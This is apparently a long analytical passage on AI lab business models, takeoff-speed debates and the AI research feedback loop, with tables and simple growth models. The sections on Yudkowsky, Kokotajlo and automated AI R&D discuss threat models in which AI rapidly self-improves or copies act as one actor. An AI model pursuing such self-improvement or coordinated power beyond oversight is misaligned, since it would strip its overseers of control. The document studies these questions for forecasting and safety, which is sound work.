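The owner of the weak model does best by opening it about 70 per cent of the way, because the model earns almost nothing until a specialist improves it. The owner of the strong model can sell it as it is. Opening it would improve the final product, but the owner would give up most of the income and pay more to release it. Qiu and colleagues find the same pattern when the players bargain over $\delta$, and note that real developers behave similarly. Closed models have led open-weight ones by several months, and Google publishes weaker open models while keeping its strongest closed.

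Qiu and colleagues built the game to study laws that favour open models. They find that if the model is strong, a modest penalty for staying closed may only make its owner poorer, and a severe penalty combined with a strict definition of openness can drive the owner out of the market.

The game understates the appeal of an API in one respect. It assumes that the specialist's cost of improving the model grows without limit as openness approaches zero, but OpenAI's first API let customers train GPT-3 on their own data without receiving its parameters. A lab can therefore keep a strong model closed and still benefit from its customers' improvements. The basic game also has only one specialist. If the owner of the strong model served fifty specialists, each in a different field, on the same terms, it would earn about 0.4 from each without having to understand any of the fields.

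### How labs sell their models in 2026

Businesses that pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly 80 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Subscriptions to Anthropic's own apps account for most of the rest. The company has never sold advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

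By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It spent $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar, on computing for research and future models. Most of what a retailer pays Anthropic for help with late parcels therefore goes toward developing later models.

Coding agents have increased metered use because one instruction from a programmer can lead to dozens of requests, as the agent reads files, changes them, runs tests and tries again. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code's revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion within six months of its launch in mid-2025, and at more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total annual rate was then $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18 per cent of it. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic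 makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth.

Revenue is therefore less evenly spread than the argument for breadth might suggest. Two unnamed customers also each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a confidential draft of its prospectus, which 龙 (2026) summarises from a Reuters report in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. In 2020 it wasn't obvious that programming would sell so well, and the companies that OpenAI named as testers worked on search, study aids and online discussion. If it had been obvious, a lab might have done nearly as well with a model that only wrote software. Now that labs know of one large market, not knowing which uses will sell is a weaker reason to stay general, unless they expect to find other large markets. They seem to expect this, since Fortune (2026) describes a year of competing releases from OpenAI and Anthropic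 for a widening range of professional work, including financial services and healthcare.

A lab that sells through a common interface still has to find customers, and Anthropic relies heavily on other companies' sales staff to do this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Anthropic's models through a supplier such as Amazon or Google, provided 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they brought in, according to a Reuters estimate that 龙 cites. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computers and compete with it, and they can see its prices. Anthropic counts the full amount of these sales as revenue and the fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told its investors that this inflates Anthropic's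 revenue by billions of dollars, so comparisons of the two companies' revenue need some care.

Customers can also leave easily. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let a customer cut back or stop with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay much of its committed spending on computing even if its customers use very little. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years. Selling to many industries protects a lab if one of them has a bad year, but it protects much less against a rival with a better general model, because customers in every industry would then have the same reason to switch.

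A lab may also compete with its own customers. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and spends $12 of that on a lab's API. If the lab sold an equally good assistant itself, it would collect the whole $20, and it would already know from its API usage that the market was growing. With Claude Code, Anthropic competes in this way with any company that builds coding tools on Claude. But if a lab takes over its customers' best ideas, other customers have reason to invest less in their products or to build them on a rival's model. In the game's terms, the specialist would stop improving the model, and the generalist would lose its share of the improvement.

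### Profit, belief and publicity as causes

None of this revenue existed when OpenAI chose its goal. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to be free of the need to make a financial return. It says it concluded in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year in computing, more than a non-profit could raise. It created a profit-making arm in March 2019. When an interviewer asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, that spring how the company would make money, he replied that it had never had any revenue and had no plans for any, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return".

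OpenAI set out to build general AI before it had a business, so API sales can't explain why it chose that goal. They may still explain why it could continue on such a scale and why others followed.

On one view, the push toward AGI came mainly from the beliefs of the early labs' founders, who took it seriously when most researchers thought the subject slightly disreputable and few investors cared about it. Like the Manhattan Project, these labs brought together talented people and a great deal of money in pursuit of a single aim. Companies that followed profit, on this view, would have improved their existing products step by step and might have taken decades longer to reach AGI. The usual objection is that inventions rarely depend on a few people. Several inventors were close to the telephone when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and once enough powerful chips were on sale, somebody would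 have trained large language models on them.

Google's history supports the believers' view, at least on timing. According to Merchant, Google had developed the transformer and was years ahead of OpenAI in language models, but it held back a comparable chatbot, partly because it feared bad publicity. Google also had the money and the customers, yet the prospect of profit had not been enough to make it release a general product. It declared an internal "code red" only after ChatGPT's success showed that the public wanted one, and then it moved within months.

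Merchant himself emphasises publicity. In his account, the story of AGI attracted investors, researchers, journalists and business customers when OpenAI had no business model. He finds that the company used the term most at important moments in its fundraising. It put AGI at the centre of its charter in April 2018, soon after announcing Elon Musk's departure, and in the headline about Microsoft's investment in 2019. Its definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work also appeals to employers who hope to save on labour.

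The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because any organisation explains its purpose when it asks for money. Merchant also records that Microsoft's announcement of a far larger investment, $10 billion in January 2023, did not mention AGI. As Merchant notes, the story could have worked equally well as marketing whether or not the founders believed in the risks. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant what he said in 2019. The founders' e-mails show both motives. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Later that year Musk wrote about the value of having the public "root for us to succeed".

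This kind of publicity is also a commercial incentive, but it works through investors rather than customers. A lab can raise money for a general model based on what AGI might be worth, even if today's customers would be content with narrow tools.

Investment patterns help a little in separating these explanations. OpenAI had talked about AGI since 2018, but according to OECD figures quoted by Merchant, generative AI received only 1 per cent of AI venture capital in 2022, or $1.3 billion. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it received 18.2 per cent, or $17.8 billion. Most investors evidently waited for a product that people used. They may have been responding to likely sales or to the excitement around ChatGPT, and only their later behaviour could show which.

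We can learn more about a lab's motives from decisions in which belief in AGI and profit conflict. OpenAI's reluctance to build a product in 2019 seems to have come from belief. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (December 2026) relayed a report that the company wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue rather than gaining users. This suggests that money now has more influence, though people who believe in AGI also need to pay for it. It would be a clearer sign if OpenAI cut long-term research that had no immediate buyer.

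Anthropic's founders have kept the power to put belief ahead of profit. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they control gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. This doesn't prove that anyone will use that power. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself, combined with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. People motivated by either belief or profit could support that plan, so it doesn't show which would come first.

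A long fall in sales would be the best test of why labs build general models. A lab that had become general to please its customers would probably cut back to the uses that still paid, such as programming. A lab that believed in general AI would keep building general models for as long as anyone funded it. If Merchant is right, labs would talk more about AGI as sales weakened, because they would need investors to replace the lost revenue. The leading labs have not faced such a fall. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue rose by almost half, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's grew by nearly 50 per cent.

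## Whether automation arrives task by task or all at once

A lab that sells one general model through one interface can offer it to translators, programmers and hospitals on the same day, but AI may not take over their work at the same time. Forecasters were arguing about this timing before OpenAI opened its first API. Workers and governments can watch the process and respond if AI takes over one task after another across several decades. If it takes over most tasks within a few months, they may see little until the change is nearly complete.

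### General ability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. A service does a bounded job for a client, such as translating a document, and then stops. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, services that develop new services work out what the client means, then build, test and later upgrade a system to do it. Drexler calls the result *comprehensive AI services* and treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. The collection can do any task without needing a single system that can do them all.

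Agents are one product among others in this scheme, and a client can buy one for a defined job without the whole collection becoming an agent. Drexler thinks there is surprisingly little practical incentive to build AGI, by which he means a single self-directed, self-improving agent. Companies and armies want particular tasks done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and services can do both. He still expected people to build AGI unless someone actively prevented it, because so many dream of doing so. This is close to the view that belief rather than profit drives the labs, although he was writing when they had little to sell.

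Drexler also sketches how a request could find the right service. A neural network can represent each task as a list of numbers, which gives it a position in an abstract space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of that space, and a request goes to a service near its position. If no service covers that position, another set of systems trains a new one, which takes extra time and computing on first use. Slower systems that can carry out full research and development serve as a further backup. Many narrow services can cover the same space as fewer broad ones, so he sees less urgency in making any one model as broad as possible.

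Automation could arrive task by task and still be fast. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of AI development itself, and the collection of AI services could then grow very quickly.

### Why firms and software seldom merge into one

The economist Robin Hanson liked this picture and asked how large the individual services would be. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, calls a service lumpy if it performs a wide set of tasks that would be much less efficient if split up. He compares the fear of one giant AI with the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end in a few enormous firms. He writes that most scholars now reject that prediction because being large has costs. A firm does better to buy something than to make it unless the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Hanson thinks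 people also overestimate how easy it is to build large software systems without much internal structure.

The critics he quotes expected automation to arrive in larger steps. Rohin Shah pointed out that systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output with no hand-designed stages in between, had beaten structured ones in vision and language. Shah expected services to come first because they need less computing, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Peter McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer, which might take hours or months longer than with a single agent if people had to divide the problem into parts and check each one. Another critic argued that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly, and that merging services would be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities.

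Hanson replied that the best machine-learning systems still had a lot of structure and that systems with a much wider scope would need more.

The point about similar abilities has held up best, since it is essentially the argument for foundation models. But Hanson's distinction between making and buying describes the rest of the industry fairly well. A lab pretrains in-house because every part of the model depends on every other part, which makes the work very hard to divide among contractors. A retailer that wants help with late parcels can buy answers through an API. So the industry has a few very large pretrained models and thousands of businesses that adapt them for their own use.

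### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the services model needed an update because it did not account for foundation models. Barnett took the model to imply that developers would train a new system from scratch for each task, using as little computing as the task allowed. Automation would then spread task by task, from those that need the least computing to those that need the most. Training each system from scratch made sense with the small training budgets of 2018, but it is extremely wasteful if adequate performance takes 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

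Barnett allowed that Drexler may not have meant this, and he was right to be cautious. Drexler's translation service draws on broad knowledge of the world, and his report suggests fine-tuning an existing service when a new task resembles an old one. The report does not, however, include the idea that a single expensive model could be the starting point for nearly every service.

Barnett illustrated the difference with invented costs. Suppose automating any task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first, and the others as economic growth made them affordable. Now suppose "general intelligence" costs $999 billion to create, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion to automate, but every later one costs a thousandth of that.

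With ten tasks and a steady budget of $250 billion a year, the two cases look like this:

| Time since the start | Tasks automated separately | Tasks automated from a general system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 1 | 1 |
| 4 years and 2 weeks | 1 | 10 |
| 8 years | 2 | 10 |
| 40 years | 10 | 10 |

The separate approach automates one task every four years. The general approach takes four years to automate its first task, then automates another every day and a half. It costs $1.009 trillion in total, compared with $10 trillion for the separate approach. At the end of the fourth year, however, both have automated exactly one task, so someone who knew only the number of automated tasks could not tell which approach was being used.

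The cliff depends on there being few tasks. With a thousand tasks instead of ten, adapting the general system to the other 999 would take almost four more years, as long as the wait for the first. If the general system costs *F*, adaptation costs *s* per task and there are *N* tasks, then

$$\frac{\text{time for the remaining tasks}}{\text{time to the first task}} = \frac{s(N-1)}{F+s}$$

In the earlier illustration, where a general model cost $1 billion and each adaptation $2 million, automating the remaining tasks would take about a fifth as long as automating the first if there were 100 tasks, and about as long if there were 500. Automation looks sudden only if adapting the model to all the tasks costs much less in total than building it. Reed's account of reinforcement learning, in which every skill needs its own practice material, would make *s* large for much of the economy. But customers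 do much of the adaptation in parallel and at their own expense, so the lab's budget does not limit that work.

### Generality by degrees

The example also assumes that the general system is useless until the last of the $999 billion is spent, which Barnett did not believe. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3. He expected that trend to continue smoothly as training compute grew.

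Suppose the $999 billion pays for ten equal improvements, each making one more task possible. At $250 billion a year, a new task would become possible about every five months, and all ten would be finished after the same four years. Sharing the cost across tasks would still make automation ten times as fast as paying for each task separately, but the tasks would be automated one by one instead of all at once. Whether automation is sudden therefore depends on how generality grows.

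Barnett roughly estimated that a model able to automate almost everything people do would need 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute than one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. If the less general model cost $100 million to train, like a leading model of early 2024, five orders of magnitude more compute at constant prices would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of a year's world output. Ten orders of magnitude would cost ten thousand years of world output. The upper end is unaffordable without far cheaper chips or far better training methods, which take time to develop. If higher spending, cheaper chips and better methods together increased effective compute fivefold a year, five orders of magnitude would take about seven years and ten would take about fourteen.

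At five factors, Barnett expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, though not one in which a single system overtakes the world within days.

### One system or millions

Barnett still credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed in the discussion that followed. He argued that all copies of GPT-4 had the same memories, received the same upgrades and, apart from differences due to their prompts, had the same values. He also argued that Drexler had depicted a modular world of tools and services from many sources, whereas the field had produced three big labs with three big models. He thought labs sold their models as services mainly for business reasons and were already moving towards agents.

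Barnett replied that GPT-4 was the sort of bounded service Drexler had in mind. It did not make long-term plans or coordinate with its copies, and nobody had seen what large groups of copies would do together. Barnett added that human assistants are general too, but human work is still divided into specialised jobs.

Kokotajlo was right about the direction of the products. Coding agents such as Claude Code are now a large part of Anthropic's business. But each agent works on the job its customer assigns, so heavy use does not by itself make the copies a single actor. Whether copies would pursue a common aim if they had one depends on their training and values, which sales figures don't measure.

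Barnett expected high fixed costs to leave only a few suppliers of leading models, and expected any lab two orders of magnitude behind the leader to have almost no market. He was about half right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models, but the market became less concentrated after 2023, and much cheaper open models still handle a substantial minority of the tokens on OpenRouter. Kokotajlo has since described a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of each of their best few AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. That would require customers to abandon the cheaper models, at least for important decisions.

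### Selling the weaker version first

In 2018, Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, starting from the fact that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. If a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect, somebody will build and sell it first, and the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the full version appears. Christiano thinks this pattern has held very well through the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

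Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, he expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI that is "merely very powerful" might raise growth to 50 per cent a year, and he expects it to take years more for growth to reach 100 per cent.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared this rule with estimates of past world output. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only cases it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Growth has therefore usually accelerated in the gradual way Christiano expects, although estimates for such early periods are very rough and nobody had machines that could replace human thought.

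A slow takeoff in this sense would not feel slow. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* adds AI output to human output, treats the two as interchangeable, and assumes that AI output triples every year. The table gives the yearly figures, with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
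| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output doubles again in the following year, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet in year 1 AI produces only about 1 per cent of the total, and in year 3 output is still growing about as fast as a fast-developing country's.

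If AI output instead grew fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI produced only a third as much as people. Total output would have risen by about a third over the previous four years. The takeoff would therefore count as fast, even though AI output had grown smoothly.

Commercial incentives can make automation arrive more suddenly in some ways and more gradually in others. Shared training costs lead a lab to build one general model, which can make many tasks automatable at once. But the lab also needs money for the next model, so it sells each version long before any version can do everything, and customers, rivals and regulators can see what is coming. A lab funded entirely by investors who believe in AGI could skip those sales, and its progress would look much more sudden from outside.

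### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in 2021, and the two then argued about it directly. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors but denied that they must have nearly as much effect. He argued that a system can contain 95 per cent of the necessary technology and have much less than 10 per cent of the impact. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced very little power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower versions of the Flyer. DeepMind's first AlphaFold led to AlphaFold 2, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

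Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but cannot build spaceships. Natural selection made people better at chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. So a small change in design can, at least sometimes, make a huge range of tasks possible at once. Christiano had already replied that AI companies constantly optimise for usefulness, which evolution did not do with chimpanzees, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this showed that the two cases differ, but not that AI's progress would be smooth.

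He also doubted that useful AI would show up in the growth figures. He said that companies could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time went on bureaucracy. AI might be able to drive cars years before regulators allowed it to. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until a system powerful enough to ignore such barriers abruptly ended the world. He expected this partly because AI might improve itself, but the argument about thresholds does not depend on self-improvement.

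If he is right, people cannot count on a warning. *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the exchange, explains that in a sudden takeoff the risks from AGI may not become any more obvious than they are now, so researchers should work on the hardest technical problems now.

The evolutionary example seems to show that a leap is possible. It is weaker evidence that companies will make one, because a lab tests and sells many versions along the way and would have a strong commercial reason to notice a half-human level of ability. Yudkowsky's point about barriers is more persuasive, and it also applies to gradual progress.

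### The forecasts and the record since 2023

Revenue has grown much as Christiano's view requires. In 2023, a supporter of slow takeoff guessed that large general models would earn about $1 billion that year and proposed using such figures as a test. Suppose that, on the fast view, AI's largest annual impact before takeoff is equally likely to fall within any of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff rules out the lowest two, which multiplies the odds in favour of slow takeoff by 1.5. Reaching $100 billion without one rules out the lowest four and multiplies the original odds by 3.

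Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of roughly $108 billion. By this test, someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of slow takeoff at about 75 per cent.

A critic objected that the fast view implies nothing about revenue, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and free programs had been doing it badly since the 1990s, so anyone could have foreseen a billion dollars of AI revenue. The objection is strong for the first billion but weaker for the hundredth, because it was not obvious that the same kind of model would sell to programmers, banks and hospitals. Still, the figure of 75 per cent depends heavily on the arbitrary range at the start. The test is also lopsided, because until a fast takeoff happens,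 each year without one can only count against it.

Growth can also be too fast to fit Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half in that quarter, a rate of almost fivefold a year. If AI output kept growing at that rate until it rivalled human output, the takeoff would be fast by the arithmetic above. Growth usually slows as a business gets larger, and it would have to slow to about threefold a year for a slow takeoff. People who cite the labs' sales as evidence for a slow takeoff should therefore be slightly less confident when those sales rise faster than expected.

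World output does not yet favour either Christiano or Yudkowsky, because both would expect the figures seen so far. The two labs' combined revenue is about a tenth of 1 per cent of world output, and world growth is nowhere near the 19 per cent a year needed for a four-year doubling. Output is also a poor measure of uneven automation. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that AI can make and $50 on goods that it can't. If the first group becomes ten times cheaper, the same basket costs $55. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. An enormous difference in technology therefore has little effect on the measured total, because the goods that AI can't make account for most of it.

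The record on generality is mixed. General models overtook specialised ones in medicine exams, programming contests and olympiad mathematics within a few years, which is consistent with Barnett's account. But customers have adopted them in an order much like Drexler's wave, with programming first and work that depends on private records or physical sensors far behind. Meta's advertising system combines the two patterns, using one expensive central model and hundreds of cheaper ones that do the work.

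A general model is supposed to make other tasks cheap to automate, yet automation did not spread from programming to the rest of the economy within weeks. One possible explanation is that today's models are still partway along Barnett's range and need to become more general. Another is that they are already general enough, but adapting them takes private data, regulatory approval and reorganised workplaces, which no lab can supply by training a larger model. Events since 2023 fit both explanations. If a lab released a much stronger model and its customers' practices stayed the same, sales should jump in many unrelated industries at once under the first explanation, but keep spreading from one industry to the next under the second.

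## When the model sold to customers also does AI research

Programming was the first large market for general models, and it is also much of the work of building them. A customer may ask a coding agent why a billing program charges some people twice, while a researcher at the lab asks the same agent why a training run keeps crashing. For both jobs, the agent has to find and fix faults in unfamiliar code, which can take hours. When the lab trains its model to do this better for customers, its own researchers get a better assistant too.

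Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training, and it overlaps most with what customers pay for. The ability to work on long tasks probably helps with both. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, a result the post cites and one close to the longest METR's test could measure.

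Customers also pay for the research. More revenue buys more compute, which sustains what *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calls the "flywheel". The *research feedback loop* is a different process, in which AI speeds up AI research and the research yields better AI, which speeds up research again. Unlike the flywheel, which always needs customers, this loop could in principle continue inside a lab that had stopped releasing its models, for as long as the lab could pay its bills.

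In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI may take over AI research before most other work. AI research is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success, and labs have more data on their own procedures than anyone else. To automate a hospital, a lab would first have to find out how the hospital works. Commercial skills still don't fully overlap with research skills. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

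### How the loop can speed up or fade

The standard model of the loop covers only software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and training methods that determine how much a lab gets out of a fixed number of chips. A lab can use better software in its research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

Let *A* be the quality of the software and *R* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. In suitable units, the model assumes that

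$$A = R^{\,r}$$

so *r* is the number of doublings of quality that a lab gains from each doubling of cumulative effort. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as good. If *r* is 0.7, it makes the software 1.6 times as good.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the lab does twice as much research each month. But the next doubling of quality also takes more effort than the last one, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. It takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much, and therefore

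$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

When *r* is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last one. The workforce is now twice as large, so it finishes in 89 per cent of the time, and progress accelerates. When *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort, so even the doubled workforce needs 135 per cent of the time, and progress slows down. When *r* is exactly 1, the effort required doubles along with the workforce, so the pace stays the same.

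The differences build up over several doublings. The first doubling in the table is assumed to take 4.5 months, the estimate Chan and colleagues use for how long better software now takes to double training efficiency.

| Doubling | Its length if *r* = 1.2 | Total time if *r* = 1.2 | Its length if *r* = 0.7 | Total time if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
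| 4th | 3.2 months | 15 months | 11 months | 30 months |
| 7th | 2.3 months | 23 months | 27 months | 7.6 years |
| 10th | 1.6 months | 28 months | 65 months | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. The lab completes them in a little over two years if *r* is 1.2, and in twenty years if *r* is 0.7.

Taken literally, the first case reaches infinite quality after about 41 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how many doublings are possible before then.

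*r* also doesn't measure how fast research goes when AI first takes it over. If the change made research five times faster straight away, the first doubling of the software would take just under a month. Even with *r* at 0.7, which makes each doubling slower than the last, the software would improve 64-fold in about thirteen months. The seventh doubling would be the first to take longer than a doubling does today.

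### Estimates of *r* and the bottlenecks it leaves out

The main estimates of *r* come from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues summarise. The study uses historical data from three subfields of AI research and finds central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, so the data favour acceleration but do not rule out the fading case in the table.

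Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson of Forethought, put the averages from that study into a slightly more elaborate version of the model. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. The pace of progress increases tenfold in about a year and a half, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the simpler version with *r* at 1.2, the same tenfold increase takes about three years, which would give governments twice as long to respond.

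The historical estimates could be too high or too low. Research effort and compute grew together in the past, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. If so, *r* would be lower than estimated when the stock of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which can miss a lot of relevant work.

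The model also assumes that a larger AI workforce has enough compute to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate without many more chips. In their alternative model, where researchers have to run larger experiments as the leading AI models grow, the two are such strong complements that adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing.

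So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Labs extrapolate from small training runs, as the scaling laws show, but some improvements may appear only at full size. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want labs to disclose more about how they use their compute.

A compromise between the two extremes comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives the formula as

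$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

With compute fixed, the pace of software progress doubles when research labour increases about 3.5-fold. Doubling the pace of overall AI progress probably takes a larger increase, because it also depends on growth in training compute, which faster researchers do not provide. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster, and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic estimated about forty times, roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, which Redwood Research considers much too high. Because these estimates differ so much, someone who knew exactly how much AI helps each researcher could still be badly wrong about how fast AI is improving.

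Tasks that AI can't do may limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and the other 20 per cent took as long as before, research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 per cent took no time, research would go only five times faster. In a 2026 paper that models chips as well as software, Davidson and others find that the loop could take off anyway if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. There are no good data on which tasks will remain.

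Training runs can also take three months or more. In the table, when *r* is 1.2, each doubling from the fifth onwards takes less than three months. A lab could keep up that pace only by repeatedly improving an existing model, as labs already do with reinforcement learning, or by making training much faster.

### Customers' machines as a reserve for research

A lab with many customers needs many machines to serve them, and in principle it could switch those machines to research. Each new customer would then add to a reserve that the lab could use if research suddenly became more valuable than sales. If a share *u* of the lab's compute serves customers, moving all of it multiplies the compute available for research by

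$$\frac{1}{1-u}$$

Anthropic has only a small reserve of customer-serving compute that it could move to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Moving all of that to research would raise research compute by at most about half. By Kahn's figures for the same period, more of the spending went to research, so the increase would be about a quarter. Both estimates are based on costs, which are only a rough measure of computing capacity.

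By Greenblatt's formula, 50 per cent more compute for experiments would speed up software progress by about 20 per cent. If the lab could also increase its AI research labour by 50 per cent, progress would be 50 per cent faster. However, the lab would lose the revenue that pays for its next machines. A lab with plenty of cash might accept that for a few months, but it would be a poor long-term plan.

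The computers that serve a lab's customers can also run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model writes around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so this compute could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

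Even 5 per cent of the lower figure would far outnumber the thousands of researchers that leading labs employ. A lab with such AI would therefore not need its customers' machines to get more researchers. It would be much more likely to run short of compute for experiments than of researchers, and the reserve adds least to experiments.

The split of compute between customers and research could change. A lab that used four-fifths of its compute to serve customers could multiply its research compute by five by switching that share to research. Anthropic would move toward such a split if its sales outgrew its research spending. For now, its customers contribute to its research mainly by paying for machines already used for research.

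### What the labs have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that labs report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives Anthropic's own figures, Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

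The share of code written by AI overstates how much research AI does, because a person may still decide what to build and check the result. The 26 per cent figure is more informative, but it cannot explain a doubling of the pace by itself. If AI does 26 per cent of the work and people do the rest, total output is only about 1.35 times what the people produce. Any larger effect has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

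Kwa (2026) tried to calculate that effect from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under several standard economic models, this implies that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher achieved. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, although AI may write longer code than people do. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

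People's own estimates are similar. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

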